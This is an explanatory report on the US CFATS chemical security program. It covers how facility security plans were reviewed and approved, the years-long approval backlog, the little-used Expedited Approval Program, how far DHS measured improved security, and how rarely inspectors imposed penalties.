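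Both sites could meet standard 1, even though a visitor might walk through the campus without noticing any security. If DHS put the laboratory in Tier 1, the university would need much better monitoring, but only in the storeroom. In a similar DHS example, a ten-acre facility with a single Tier 2 asset could put a Tier 2 barrier around that asset and a Tier 4 barrier around everything else.

CISA gave another argument for this variety on its web page *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*. If every site has different protection, an attacker has to solve a new problem each time. This is plausible for attackers who plan carefully, but variety only helps if each site's protection is also good.

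The flexibility helped the laboratory less than the plant. Some commenters complained that DHS had written the guidance mainly for large industrial manufacturers, citing unstaffed sites, small urban facilities, and fuel depots that receive hundreds of trucks a day. DHS replied that it knew facilities differed and might consider tailored guidance later. It also declined a request to help write alternative plans for universities. A small site with no security specialist could design its own solution but had few examples to work from.

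### From submission to approval

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rule gave a facility 120 days to submit its plan, unless DHS set a different deadline. The plan had to address every weakness the facility found in its vulnerability assessment. It also had to describe the security measures the facility had chosen, explain how they met each applicable standard at the level required for the facility's tier, and show how they would work against particular kinds of attack, such as a truck bomb or an assault on foot.

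Once a plan had passed the paper review and received its letter of authorization, inspectors visited the site. According to a Department of Homeland Security fact sheet, they observed the site, read documents, tested equipment and interviewed people such as the security officer and the operations manager. They also compared the chemicals on site with the facility's latest Top-Screen. They were checking whether the plan described the site accurately and whether its measures were good enough.

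A facility had several chances to revise its plan before DHS could disapprove it. It could edit the plan while the inspectors were still on site and, according to DHS's *What to Expect from a CFATS Authorization Inspection* (2014), for another 30 days afterwards. DHS then sent either a letter of approval or a notice of deficiency, which explained the faults and set a date for a new version. DHS could formally disapprove the plan only if the new version also fell short. The company could then ask for a hearing before a DHS lawyer who had not worked on the investigation or enforcement, and DHS had the initial burden of proving its facts. Congress later let facilities in Tiers 3 and 4 skip the authorization inspection if they adopted a fixed set of measures.

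A company could get its plan approved before all the security measures in it, such as fences, were in place, as long as the plan gave a timetable for installing the rest.

After approval, the facility had to audit its own compliance every year, and DHS carried out regular compliance inspections. In a presentation to the industry, CISA (2022) said these inspections were meant to ensure that the facility was still carrying out the measures in its approved plan, fully and on schedule. According to a second DHS fact sheet, inspectors also checked whether those measures still met the standards. If they found problems, the company might have to correct them or rewrite part of the plan.

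Inspectors normally gave at least 24 hours' notice and arranged the date with the company. The rule allowed surprise inspections only in urgent cases or when delay might seriously harm security. Notice makes little difference when an inspector is looking at a wall, but it matters more for daily habits, such as whether guards check badges, because staff can behave unusually well for a day.

### Alternative programs

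A company could submit an "alternative security program" instead of writing its plan in the government's format. The program might come from an industry association, another outside body, or a local, state or federal agency. DHS could accept it if it provided an equivalent level of security. This suited companies that had already written security plans.

A facility in any tier could use an Alternative Security Program in place of a site security plan. Only Tier 4 facilities could also use one in place of the vulnerability assessment. The Department of Homeland Security said in 2007 that it set this limit because it needed a common basis for comparing risks at facilities in the higher-risk tiers.

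Commenters on the draft rule understood the option differently. One association proposed that companies only submit a form stating that they had an alternative plan. An advocacy group wanted DHS to judge each facility's own plan and never approve a program wholesale. DHS required enough detail to judge whether the security was equivalent, and it inspected facilities against the alternative program's terms.

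Security measures taken to meet other agencies' rules could also count. CISA's *Regulatory Requirements that Satisfy CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)* gives the example of the federal identity card for transportation workers. The government had already checked a cardholder's criminal history and possible terrorist ties, so the employer did not need to repeat those checks. But the facility still had to address all 18 standards, and DHS had refused a request to treat compliance with another agency's rules as automatic compliance with CFATS.

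### Secrecy

The standards were public, but DHS protected information about individual facilities, including their security plans, as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. In 2007 DHS had intended to restrict the guidance too, because it would contain sensitive information about security measures, but the department published the draft for comment in 2008.

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information included vulnerability assessments, site security plans, alternative programs, inspection documents and DHS letters approving plans. CISA required anyone who wanted access to be an authorized user with a "need to know." Holders had to keep the information in a safe or another secure container when it was not with them. CISA's cover sheet for these documents, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, warns that unauthorized release can bring civil penalties and that the material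 is treated as classified in legal proceedings.

Local officials had no automatic right to see it either. DHS's *Disclosure of CVI by Facilities to State, Local, and Tribal Agencies* required a federal inspector to confirm that a police officer or emergency manager was an authorized user with a need to know before the company could share its information. This was in tension with standard 9, which expected companies to prepare for an attack with the help of those officials.

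The case for secrecy was strong because a vulnerability assessment lists a site's weak points. But secrecy also prevented neighbors, journalists and researchers from seeing what DHS accepted as "vigorous" security, or whether it treated similar facilities alike. Companies could not compare their plans with their competitors'. Outside checking had to come mainly from people with special access, such as GAO's auditors.

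### Could the suggestions become rules?

A few companies that commented on the 2008 draft expected inspectors to treat the optional guidance, or checklists based on it, as a "de facto" standard. They argued that this would break the law, because DHS would in effect be rejecting plans for lacking particular measures. They asked DHS to rule this out in the guidance and explain how inspectors would use it.

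DHS answered that inspectors would "naturally" use the guidance to inform their work but would not treat it as a checklist. It considered the existing disclaimers sufficient and made no change on this point. In response to other comments, it cut the disclaimers to one at the front and the footer on each page.

The dispute over armed guards gives an idea of what DHS had in mind. One metric under standard 4 referred to detecting armed intruders and starting a response that would lead to someone intercepting them. Six commenters took this as a hidden requirement to hire armed guards, which they considered dangerous and expensive. DHS replied that a site could instead detect and delay the intruders long enough for local police to intervene, or install a system that quickly made the chemical harmless if attackers breached its container. An inspector with a simple checklist would probably have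 missed the second option.

DHS was right about the legal position, but its reply does not remove the practical worry. DHS said that a facility that met every metric would probably comply. Anyone with an original idea had to persuade an official that it was just as good, so a cautious manager with a deadline would tend to copy the examples even without pressure from an inspector. DHS also wrote the guidance partly to make its staff evaluate plans consistently. The more consistent the evaluations were, the more easily companies could predict what inspectors would accept, and the more reason they had to supply exactly that.

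This would not necessarily have been bad. One commenter wanted the guidance to be more prescriptive, and a small distributor might well prefer a clear list to the freedom to design its own security. It would have been harmful if inspectors insisted on an example that did not suit the site. The companies' comments and DHS's replies came before DHS had inspected any facility against the final guidance, so they are evidence of what companies feared and what DHS promised, not of how inspectors later behaved.

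### What kind of rule was it?

DHS's guidance took a definition of performance standards from Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), a law review article on the uses and limits of such rules. *Performance-Based Regulation* places rules on a spectrum from pure performance standards to pure design standards, according to how much discretion they leave to the firm. By that test, CFATS was close to the performance end, because DHS could not insist on particular measures.

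Besides giving firms discretion, a performance standard has to let someone check whether they have met the goal. DHS quoted a second definition, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which includes "criteria for verifying compliance". A limit on air pollution meets this condition easily, because an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. Under CFATS, the desired outcome was that an attack would fail. Terrorists attack chemical facilities so rarely that an inspector would almost never see this outcome, and a year without an attack is little evidence that a facility's security would stop one.

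A regulator can stage attacks as a substitute for real ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews security plans, as DHS did. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) also refers to NRC's evaluation of "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers test a plant's defenses. DHS's published descriptions of CFATS inspections include equipment tests but no mock attacks. Equipment tests could show whether an alarm worked, but not whether the alarm, the fence and the police response would together defeat a real assault.

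DHS also did not define an attack that every site had to withstand. The guidance lists scenarios such as an assault team or a vehicle bomb, but DHS presented them as aids to analysis and did not require facilities to be able to defend against each one. A lighter approach made practical sense because mock attacks at more than 3,000 sites would have been expensive, and some sites had no staff present.

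Inspectors could check whether a company had studied its weaknesses, written a sensible plan and carried it out. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer use the title phrase for rules that make firms plan and manage their own work toward a public goal. Governments have used such rules for workplace safety in Australia, mines in the United States and railways in Britain. The approach suits industries where firms differ greatly and results are hard to measure, and both are true of chemical security.

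Much of CFATS fits this description. The rule required a vulnerability assessment, a written plan, a yearly self-audit, training, responsible officials and records. It also had some prescriptive parts, such as the four background checks and a duty to keep most security records for at least three years. The most accurate label is probably management-based regulation with performance goals. "Outcome-based" fairly describes the freedom companies had, but it could mislead readers into thinking that DHS measured outcomes.

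When a regulator can measure results, a company's poor choices eventually show up in the measurements. Under CFATS, a poor choice would show up only if a reviewer or inspector recognized it, or if someone attacked the site. Companies also had a reason to promise little, because inspectors could later find that a measure in the approved plan was missing. The expected level for each tier was meant to keep plans from being too modest, but DHS described it mostly in words such as "vigorous" and "very low". The program therefore depended heavily on the skill and consistency of the people who read the plans.

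## Why did approving security plans take years?

In December 2012, more than five years after issuing the rule, DHS first notified facilities that it had approved their security plans. By then, GAO reported, the department had spent about $442 million on the program. The office in charge had not written guidance for its reviewers, lacked people with the right skills, and for a time sent every plan through one final reviewer. Poor management explains most of the early delay, though the flexible standards also made each plan slower to judge.

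### Money and staff

Some of the delay came before DHS had any plans to review. When Congress passed Section 550, DHS had no chemical security office and no inspectors, so it had to hire staff while it collected Top-Screens and vulnerability assessments. It began assigning final tiers and asking for plans only in May 2009, according to *Statement for the Record*, testimony by two senior officials to a House subcommittee (Spaulding and Wulf, 2012). The first plans were due 120 days later, around September 2009. DHS then took about three years to approve one.

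The table puts Shea's figures for funding and staff beside GAO's count of authorization inspections.

| Fiscal year | Funding ($ million) | Full-time staff | Authorization inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 22 | 0 | no data |
| 2008 | 50 | 21 | no data |
| 2009 | 78 | 78 | no data |
| 2010 | 103 | 246 | 3 |
| 2011 | 96 | 257 | 6 |
| 2012 | 93 | 242 | 18 |

The funding adds up to GAO's figure of $442 million, although at least $5 million of it was for separate rules on ammonium nitrate.

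ISCD had close to its full staff by fiscal year 2010, yet it carried out only three authorization inspections that year. A staff shortage can explain the slow start, when the field staff consisted of about 30 officers on loan from another part of DHS, but not the slow pace in 2010 and 2011. Inspectors made more than 800 visits in those years to help companies prepare their paperwork, but very few plans got as far as an inspection.

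Sources differ slightly on when DHS first approved a plan. GAO dates the first notifications to December 2012, while Spaulding and Wulf testified that DHS had approved two Tier 1 plans by 17 September. DHS may have made the decisions before it sent the letters. By the end of the year, ISCD had approved only 18 plans, all with conditions.

### The leaked memorandum

ISCD got a new director and deputy director in July 2011. Under Secretary Rand Beers asked them to review the program and wanted the director to look at it as an outsider would. She surveyed the staff, watched them review plans, and in November sent Beers a memorandum on the problems she saw. The memorandum leaked, and Fox News published it on 22 December, according to Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS*.

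The director's main point was that ISCD had not approved any security plans or carried out any compliance inspections five years after the law passed. GAO analyzed her memorandum for Congress the following summer and reported that she blamed a lack of planning, weak internal controls, and staff who lacked the necessary skills. She described the plan review as overly complicated and full of bottlenecks. ISCD had no established process for compliance inspections and no proper system for recording its decisions. She also complained of poor hiring, heavy reliance on contractors, little support from the offices above hers, and loose control over official vehicles, purchase cards and travel.

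Beers told Congress that the memorandum was not a formal audit, lacked context in places, and left out the progress ISCD had made with companies. Another official thought it was too negative. These criticisms are fair, because one manager based the memorandum largely on her own observations. But they don't change the number of approved plans, and 11 of the 12 managers who had to carry out the repairs told GAO that the repairs were necessary.

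According to the memorandum, the early reviewers used the 18 standards as prescriptive criteria, contrary to the spirit of the law. This is particularly relevant to outcome-based rules. ISCD explained that it had never given the reviewers guidance on how to weigh a plan's merits. Companies had received their own guidance in May 2009.

Suppose a site had a modest outer fence but a very strong vault around its only dangerous chemical. A reviewer who treated the standards as a checklist might reject the plan because of the fence, while a reviewer who considered the whole site might accept it. In 2008, some companies had predicted that officials would turn the flexible standards into a checklist. They were partly right, but they had expected inspectors to cause the problem, and it began with the people reviewing the plans.

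The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) finished its own review in March 2013, covering the program's management as well as the tiering errors. According to DHS OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2013), inadequate tools, poorly executed processes and too little feedback to companies had slowed progress. Confusing terminology and a lack of suitable measures had also led people to misunderstand how far the program had come. Staff believed that managers suppressed or punished dissent. The inspector general could not substantiate any such case but thought the program office's culture encouraged the belief.

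The inspector general made 24 recommendations, of which ISCD fully accepted 19, partly accepted one and rejected four. The same review found that the regulated companies complained about how DHS ran the program but considered it necessary because it created a level playing field across a diverse industry.

### Two new ways to review a plan

ISCD replaced its review process twice in less than a year. Under the first replacement, in late 2011, reviewers were to consider how a site's layers of security worked together to meet the intent of each standard. This fixed the checklist problem, but a bottleneck remained because specialists in physical security, computer security and chemicals read their parts of each plan one after another, and then a single quality reviewer checked all the plans. ISCD authorized about 60 plans this way before abandoning the process as unsustainable.

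The second replacement began in July 2012. Contractors did a technical check, and then a team of specialists and field inspectors reviewed the plan together. If reviewers found a serious gap, they returned the plan to the company at once instead of finishing the review, and an inspector visited to help fix the problem. Under the old process, a company didn't learn that anything was missing until the review was complete.

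ISCD also decided that a plan did not have to be perfect before an inspection. If the section on computer security was unclear, for example, ISCD could authorize the plan on condition that inspectors settled the question on site. This probably avoided a lot of correspondence, since inspectors can often quickly see what a company did not explain clearly in writing.

Officials called the new process a "quantum leap", but GAO could not confirm this because ISCD had kept no data on how long earlier reviews took. ISCD had also kept few records of its early decisions, and many of the people who made them had left. The managers who remained told GAO that much of their account was their best guess, so every explanation of the delay, including the ones here, is uncertain.

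### The estimate of seven to nine years

GAO's best-known finding about the program came from a simple calculation. About 3,500 facilities had a final tier in January 2013. ISCD had started reviewing 380 of their plans, which left about 3,120 in the queue. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month under the new process:

- At 40 a month, or 480 a year, 3,120 plans would take 6.5 years.
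- At 30 a month, or 360 a year, they would take 8.7 years.

GAO rounded this to seven to nine years and estimated eight to ten for the whole system, including compliance inspections. These estimates left out about 900 facilities that did not yet have a final tier, which would have added roughly two years or more at the same rates. They also left out the time ISCD would need to revisit approved plans once DHS had decided how to check employees against the terrorist watchlist.

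GAO used a monthly rate forecast by the officials in charge, which was far higher than the rate ISCD had achieved so far. ISCD had approved 18 plans in the last six months of 2012, or three a month, and at that pace clearing the queue would have taken almost 90 years. Officials hoped that later in 2013 they would reach 50 a month, but GAO did not use that figure because it was unsure whether or when ISCD would get there.

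### How DHS cleared the backlog

Approvals rose quickly, from 40 in the April 2013 edition of Shea's report to 348 in the November 2013 edition. That is about 41 a month, almost exactly the faster of GAO's two rates. At that pace, clearing the backlog would still have taken years, so the early rise did not prove GAO's estimate wrong.

More site visits made this possible. ISCD carried out 35 authorization inspections in the last three months of 2012, more than in the previous three fiscal years together, and had reached 131 by 1 March 2013. In May 2014 GAO described further steps to save time. Inspectors now called ahead to settle technical questions, and one or two of them spent a day at a site instead of a larger group spending several. A company with more than seven regulated facilities could document their common procedures once instead of separately for each facility. DHS also encouraged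 alternative security programs, which some companies found easier to prepare.

A later edition of Shea's report put the total at 900 approved plans. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) projected in February 2015 that some plans would wait "at least several years". Later that year, GAO estimated that the remaining 900 or so would take nine to twelve months, which implies 75 to 100 approvals a month. DHS told Congress in a December 2016 report that it had eliminated the backlog. This took less than four years from the date of GAO's earlier count, about half the time GAO had first estimated.

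Along with faster work, a drop in the number of high-risk facilities shortened the queue. The number fell by about a third, from 4,433 in September 2012 to 2,947 in September 2016. Many companies had reduced or removed their dangerous chemicals, and others had closed sites. GAO had assumed in its calculation that every facility in the queue would stay there.

Early approvals also meant less than they seemed to. As of February 2014, every approval was still conditional on the watchlist checks, which DHS had yet to settle. ISCD had carried out only 12 compliance inspections by then, so it had little evidence of whether companies were following their approved plans.

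### How much of the delay came from flexibility?

Flexible standards take longer to apply. Plans could differ between facilities, so reviewers needed expert judgment about fences, computers and chemicals, and ISCD had to compete with other agencies, and even other parts of DHS, for such specialists. Companies were also unsure what to write, and ISCD officials blamed part of the delay on the uneven quality of the plans. Even under the improved process, they expected a plan to take about six months if nothing went wrong, and up to 20 months if it went back to the company for changes.

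The ban on requiring particular measures also made it hard for ISCD to give advice. Its officials told GAO that they could not be prescriptive even when suggesting improvements. Of 11 trade associations that answered GAO's questions, four said that ISCD's outreach had not helped their members understand the standards. One of them wanted more explanation of what would or would not comply. Another respondent said that the industry had asked for a tip sheet on writing plans in 2009, and that ISCD took three years to produce it.

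ISCD had approved no security plans in 2011, but it approved hundreds in 2013 under the same law and standards, after changing how it managed the reviews. The flexible standards had not required ISCD to send everything through one person, or to keep reading a plan it already knew was inadequate. Reviewers who treated the standards as fixed criteria also added rigidity that Congress had tried to avoid.

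A flexible rule needs an explanation of each site's security, but DHS also chose to require paperwork that wasn't necessary. One company's plan covered 1,400 questions and ran to nearly 300 pages. Nine of the 11 associations called the online forms burdensome, and ISCD agreed that companies had to enter the same information more than once.

The comparison between 2011 and 2013 may overstate management's share of the blame, because ISCD got faster partly by asking for less before it approved a plan. It accepted imperfect submissions, attached conditions, and shortened its visits. If these changes removed only wasted effort, management was to blame for nearly all of the earlier delay, but if they also made reviews less thorough, part of that delay came from careful review. GAO's reports on the recovery do not settle this, because they measure how many plans ISCD approved and not how well it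 judged them.

Bad management probably explains why DHS approved nothing for so long, and the need to judge thousands of different plans probably explains why even a better-run office needed several more years. Congress and DHS's leaders also share some responsibility. They set up a program with no staff and a six-month deadline for its rules. Shea, citing the inspector general, reports that an ISCD working group later asked for 64 more inspectors and did not get them. In 2012 a House subcommittee proposed cutting the program's budget by about half, to $45.4 million, just as inspections were resuming. Congress eventually provided $78 million.

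### The 2014 act and its shortcut

In December 2014, the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act replaced Section 550. It kept most of the existing system, extended it for four years, and created the Expedited Approval Program for facilities in Tiers 3 and 4. Members of Congress wanted the program to speed up approvals and reduce the burden on smaller companies, which often had no specialists to write a plan.

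For the new option, DHS published a list in May 2015 of measures that would satisfy the 18 standards. GAO counted 157 measures, and they were much more specific than the 2009 guidance. For instance, a facility had to practice its response plans at least every two years and start its extra precautions within eight hours of a warning of a heightened threat. If it relied on a fence or wall, the list prescribed the materials and height.

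On a form, the company ticked a box for each security measure it had in place, and it could promise to add others later, normally within 12 months. An owner or operator then signed a certification under penalty of perjury. ISCD staff checked that the form was complete and adequate, but did not carry out an authorization inspection. Inspectors would first visit about a year later, to check compliance.

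The expedited program was less rigid than its reputation, because its list of measures still left facilities some choice. CISA's *DHS Guidance for the Expedited Approval Program* (2015) let a facility detect intruders with sensors, cameras or people, and accepted nine types of sensor. A facility could also replace a listed measure if it explained how the substitute met the same standard.

### Why almost nobody used it

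GAO found that two of 2,496 eligible facilities had used the expedited program by April 2017. One of the two had since left it because DHS no longer considered the site high-risk.

There were only two such facilities, and both were the kind of company Congress had in mind. Each was a small operation that stored a single listed chemical and had no staff with much experience in chemical security. They told GAO that the list helped them quickly work out what they needed and reduced the cost of applying. A contractor who prepared one of the plans estimated that the facility had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees.

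ISCD officials thought few facilities used the shortcut mainly because of its timing. When it opened in June 2015, ISCD had already approved ordinary plans or alternative programs for 1,463 of about 2,400 facilities in the two tiers, or 61 percent. Most of the others had at least submitted one and had little reason to start again. The guidance also required any facility that already had its final tier when the act passed to apply by 13 November 2015, which left about five months. By June 2016, 2,194 facilities had submitted a plan or program in the ordinary way, one had used the shortcut, and 49 had yet to submit anything.

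GAO also interviewed officials from 11 industry organizations, and heard several complaints about the option itself:

- **Strictness:** Officials from five organizations considered some or most of the measures too strict for the lower tiers, while two thought them fair or appropriate.
- **Lack of choice:** ISCD and six organizations said that the prescriptive measures had probably put some facilities off. ISCD and four organizations said that they could also attract some.
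- **No early inspection:** According to ISCD, some companies valued the authorization inspection because it taught them something about their own security.
- **Legal risk:** One ISCD official and one industry official thought the perjury form might deter people, although the two users were not worried by it.

The first complaint arose because ISCD had to approve any plan with the right boxes ticked, and no inspector would see the site for about a year. The measures on the list therefore had to be strict enough to protect even a badly run facility, which made them excessive for a well-run one. For example, a Tier 4 site might have inspected vehicles at random under the ordinary process, but ISCD could not tell from a form whether a random system worked well, so the list required facilities to inspect every vehicle before letting it in.

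The application rules added to the risk. A company had only one attempt, and if ISCD found the plan deficient on its face, the company had to write an ordinary plan instead. Industry representatives might have pointed out some of these problems in advance. One industry council offered to help write the guidance, but ISCD declined because the act allowed only 180 days to produce it.

The fact that only two of 2,496 facilities used the shortcut is weak evidence that companies dislike prescriptive rules, because most of the 2,496 had already done the work it was supposed to save. A fair test would have offered facilities both routes in 2009, before anyone had written a plan. The low number also reflects this particular list, which had strict measures and allowed only one attempt. ISCD never studied why facilities stayed away, and GAO's 11 interviews don't represent the whole industry.

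The figures show that the list of approved measures offered in 2015 did not noticeably reduce the backlog, and that most companies found flexibility acceptable once they had done the work it required. They cannot show how many companies found the list useful, because any company could copy its measures into an ordinary plan. DHS suggested in its report to Congress that facilities might do this, including some outside the program, but nobody counted them.

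## Did CFATS make facilities more secure?

CFATS probably made many facilities more secure, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. Companies added security measures, some gave up dangerous chemicals, and inspectors often found problems that companies then had to fix. DHS's best-known figure for the program's success tracks the measures in companies' security plans, not how likely an attack was to fail.

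### The "almost 60 percent" claim

A month after the program lapsed in 2023, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told a conference that CFATS had improved the security posture of high-risk facilities by nearly 60 percent, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The American Chemistry Council had used the same number that summer and credited it to DHS, but described it as an increase in facilities' "security measures," according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. In September 2019, David Wulf, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, told Congress that facilities achieved "a 55% increase" in overall security on average, as The Washington Times (2019) reported.

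These figures probably come from a scoring system that ISCD began to develop in 2016. The link is an inference, but the system was meant to produce this kind of number, and GAO described it a year before Wulf's testimony. In its security plan, a company answered questions such as whether the site had a perimeter fence and what type it was. ISCD gave each answer a numerical value, grouped the values under five headings (detection, delay, response and mitigation, cyber security, and security management), and combined them into one score for the facility. It measured the increase in security as the difference between the score of the first plan submitted and the score at approval.

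A percentage increase in such a score is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a hypothetical site goes from 50 points to 80, a rise of 60 percent. If ISCD had given every site 50 extra points to start, the same improvements would take the site from 100 to 130, a rise of 30 percent. Neither percentage measures how much less likely an attack is to succeed, because a site earns points for a better fence even if the thief is an employee with a key.

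The starting point could also bias the result in either direction. Many first plans were poorly written, so part of the increase may come from companies describing their existing security more fully the second time. But some companies improved their security before they submitted anything because they knew the rules were coming, and the score did not capture those improvements. An approved plan could also include measures that the company had promised but not yet installed.

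ISCD officials told GAO in 2018 that they did not intend the score to measure risk reduction. GAO thought they should try to measure the reduction in at least one part of risk, vulnerability. It suggested that ISCD use each facility's vulnerability assessment to set a baseline, then record how much the vulnerability fell as inspectors confirmed that new measures were in place. The officials objected that it was hard to know how vulnerable a facility had been before it entered the program. This is a real difficulty, but DHS had collected vulnerability assessments from the beginning, so it had a starting point.

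DHS agreed to GAO's recommendation. Wulf (2019) wrote in *The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* that the department had "developed and begun reporting a risk reduction metric". GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2020, so it was apparently not satisfied.

The metric DHS used before 2016 was worse. It reported the percentage of the 18 standards that Tier 1 and Tier 2 facilities had met, and GAO found in 2015 that this included security that companies had before CFATS. It also counted planned measures once their deadlines had passed, whether or not anyone had checked them. If an inspector later found that a measure was missing, ISCD did not correct the figure.

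### What companies spent

Spending gives a rough check on these claims, because large improvements in security usually cost money. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) compared the original cost forecast with data from the program's first ten years. It estimated that CFATS had cost companies $1.68 billion, 83 percent less than the forecast $9.84 billion. The table gives the components in millions of 2017 dollars, discounted at 7 percent a year.

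| Cost to companies over ten years | 2007 forecast | 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, such as fences and cameras | 6,126 | 112 |
| Site security officers' time | 2,322 | 953 |
| Personnel and readiness | 977 | 458 |
| Online reports, assessments and plans | 401 | 115 |
| Other | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 9,838 | 1,682 |

The forecast was too high partly because DHS had expected to regulate 5,000 facilities, but the analysis counted 3,216. Most of the gap, though, comes from the first row. Companies spent $112 million on security measures, or about $35,000 for each regulated facility over ten years. The time of the people responsible for security made up more than half of the total cost.

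CISA says spending on equipment was small because many facilities already had fences, alarms and similar measures when CFATS took effect, and because the flexible standards let companies find cheaper solutions than DHS had assumed. The second explanation supports outcome-based rules. The first suggests that CFATS changed less than its supporters say, although CISA could not tell whether companies had installed those measures for ordinary business reasons or because they expected regulation.

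The 60 percent claim could still be true despite the low spending, because a company can gain a lot of security cheaply by locking a storage cage, keeping a proper inventory or limiting who may order a chemical. But at that level of spending, the typical facility is unlikely to have made major physical changes. The $112 million is an estimate from the plans that companies submitted, so it leaves out anything they bought earlier in anticipation of the rules.

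Other programs may also account for some of the improvement. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) identified eight federal safety or security programs with requirements or guidance that generally matched at least half of the 18 CFATS standards. At least 550 of the 3,300 CFATS facilities were also subject to other federal programs.

### Facilities that gave up their chemicals

DHS (2012) told Congress that more than 2,700 facilities had eliminated, reduced or otherwise modified their holdings of dangerous chemicals since the program began, and that it no longer considered them high-risk. This is better evidence than a plan score in one respect, because a chemical that has been removed cannot be stolen from the site, so nobody has to judge how well the guards or the fence would protect it.

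The number is still hard to use as a measure of the program's effect. It covers everything from removing a chemical completely to changing how much of it the site held, and it is much larger than the "hundreds" of voluntary changes that the Congressional Research Service reported. The two counts may cover different things. Some of the changes in either count may have been made for ordinary business reasons. Wulf told Congress in 2019 that he was "pretty certain" that closures of facilities in the program had nothing to do with CFATS.

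The count of facilities that left the program also does not show where the chemicals went. A company that keeps less on site may order smaller deliveries more often, which puts more trucks on the road, or may buy from a supplier that now has to hold more. Theft probably becomes harder if one well-guarded distributor stores a chemical that 20 small sites used to hold, but it may become easier if the stock moves to a site just below the reporting threshold. In 2012, the count was still based largely on companies' own reports.

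Despite these doubts, the removals are probably the program's most solid achievement. The program rewarded companies for holding smaller amounts of hazardous chemicals, and having less on site protects the public even if the site's guards and alarms are poor.

### Inspections and penalties

Compliance inspections started only in September 2013, and the first results were poor. GAO examined the reports on 69 facilities that inspectors had visited by February 2015 and found that 34 had missed the deadline for at least one security measure in their approved plan. The deadlines were usually six to twelve months after approval, and the companies had proposed the measures themselves.

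A facility could be on GAO's list because of one late camera, even if most of its other measures were working, so the list doesn't show that half the facilities were badly protected. But ISCD officials agreed that a facility remained vulnerable until it had installed what it promised. The sample is small, and GAO does not present the 69 facilities as representative of the rest.

A company that disobeyed an order to correct such a violation could face fines of up to $25,000 a day. Inspectors recommended enforcement against only one of the 34 facilities, and ISCD decided against it. They recommended a second inspection for 12 others and neither step for the remaining 21. The extra time companies needed ranged from three weeks to a year. ISCD had no written procedure for any of this, so GAO could not tell whether the differences were justified. DHS later revised its procedures, and GAO was reviewing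 them in February 2019.

Inspections rose from 50 in fiscal year 2014 to 1,571 in fiscal year 2017. By May 2018 ISCD had done 3,553 inspections and issued two orders for corrective action, both to Tier 4 facilities. One facility's security plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of the chemical storage cage, but inspectors found neither. The plan also lacked measures for monitoring restricted areas, which suggests that reviewers had approved it despite a basic gap. At the other, inspectors could not confirm that the intrusion alarm worked, and someone from outside the company may have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check. Both companies fixed the problems.

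DHS issued five other orders to four facilities from fiscal year 2015 onwards, with penalties totaling $38,691.88. That is less than the maximum fine for two days of a single violation. All five orders concerned paperwork the companies had failed to submit, either a Top-Screen or an acceptable security plan.

GAO counted missing measures in 2015, when it reported 34 failures out of 69, and formal orders in 2018, when it reported two out of 3,553 inspections. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't show that compliance had become nearly perfect. If an inspector found a missing lock and persuaded the manager to install one, that would add to the first count but not the second. A CISA official told the August 2023 conference that the program had been carrying out 160 inspections a month and that more than one in three identified an issue. Security problems evidently remained common,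 and CISA rarely used formal penalties to solve them.

The continuing problems can support either side. Inspectors found weaknesses that companies had missed or ignored, which is a good reason to have inspectors, but many facilities had not kept up their security between visits, even after years in the program. Which matters more depends on how serious the problems were and whether they recurred at the same facilities. It may no longer be possible to find out. GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security* says that GAO wanted to study the inspection and violation data but found them too unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them properly.

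### Was the program too friendly to industry?

Brian Harrell, a former CISA assistant director whose responsibilities included the chemical security office, thought the industry had grown too comfortable. In HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023), he said that the chemical sector "loves this regulation" because the standards never matured, there were almost no fines, and compliance never became more expensive. He called it "a bit backwards" that the few companies DHS fined were small businesses.

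Harrell considered the program useful and thought it reduced risk, but he wanted it modernized to justify its historical cost, which he put at $1 billion. His description of the fines fits GAO's figures, and the low costs in CISA's analysis help explain why companies did not mind the rules. Industry support is therefore weak evidence that the program worked well. A company might support a regulation because it improves security, because it forces competitors to meet the same standard, or because it requires little.

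ISCD officials had a reasonable answer to the complaint about fines, which was that there were few formal orders because their policy was to work with companies until they complied. According to CISA (2020), the program had made 8,284 visits to help companies comply and 6,701 compliance inspections up to November 2020. Representatives of six chemical companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council later told GAO that their close relationships with CISA staff had let them discuss possible vulnerabilities candidly, without fear of sanctions.

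CISA had regulated these companies, so they had an interest in praising a lenient approach. The argument still makes sense, particularly for outcome-based rules. An inspector who visits for a day or two cannot discover every weakness at a large plant. The staff know that the back gate sticks or that the night guard often works alone, and they are less likely to mention it if doing so could lead to a fine.

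An agency can combine cooperation with penalties by promising leniency for problems that a company reports promptly and punishing those that it hides or leaves unfixed. ISCD had the power to punish companies but almost never used it for poor security. Whether this did much harm depends on how quickly companies fixed problems without the threat of a fine, and the surviving evidence on that is mostly the early and unimpressive sample from 2015.

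The cooperative approach also depended on individual inspectors. Three of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed in 2018 complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS officials attributed this to the flexibility of the standards. Both could be right, and a company that sees only its own facilities can't easily tell legitimate variation from arbitrary treatment.

### How flexible standards went out of date

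Supporters of outcome-based rules often argue that they age well. A rule that requires a particular lock becomes obsolete when thieves learn to open it, whereas a company required to keep thieves out would have to replace the lock. The CFATS standard on cyber sabotage was general in this way, and it is as sensible now as it was in 2007.

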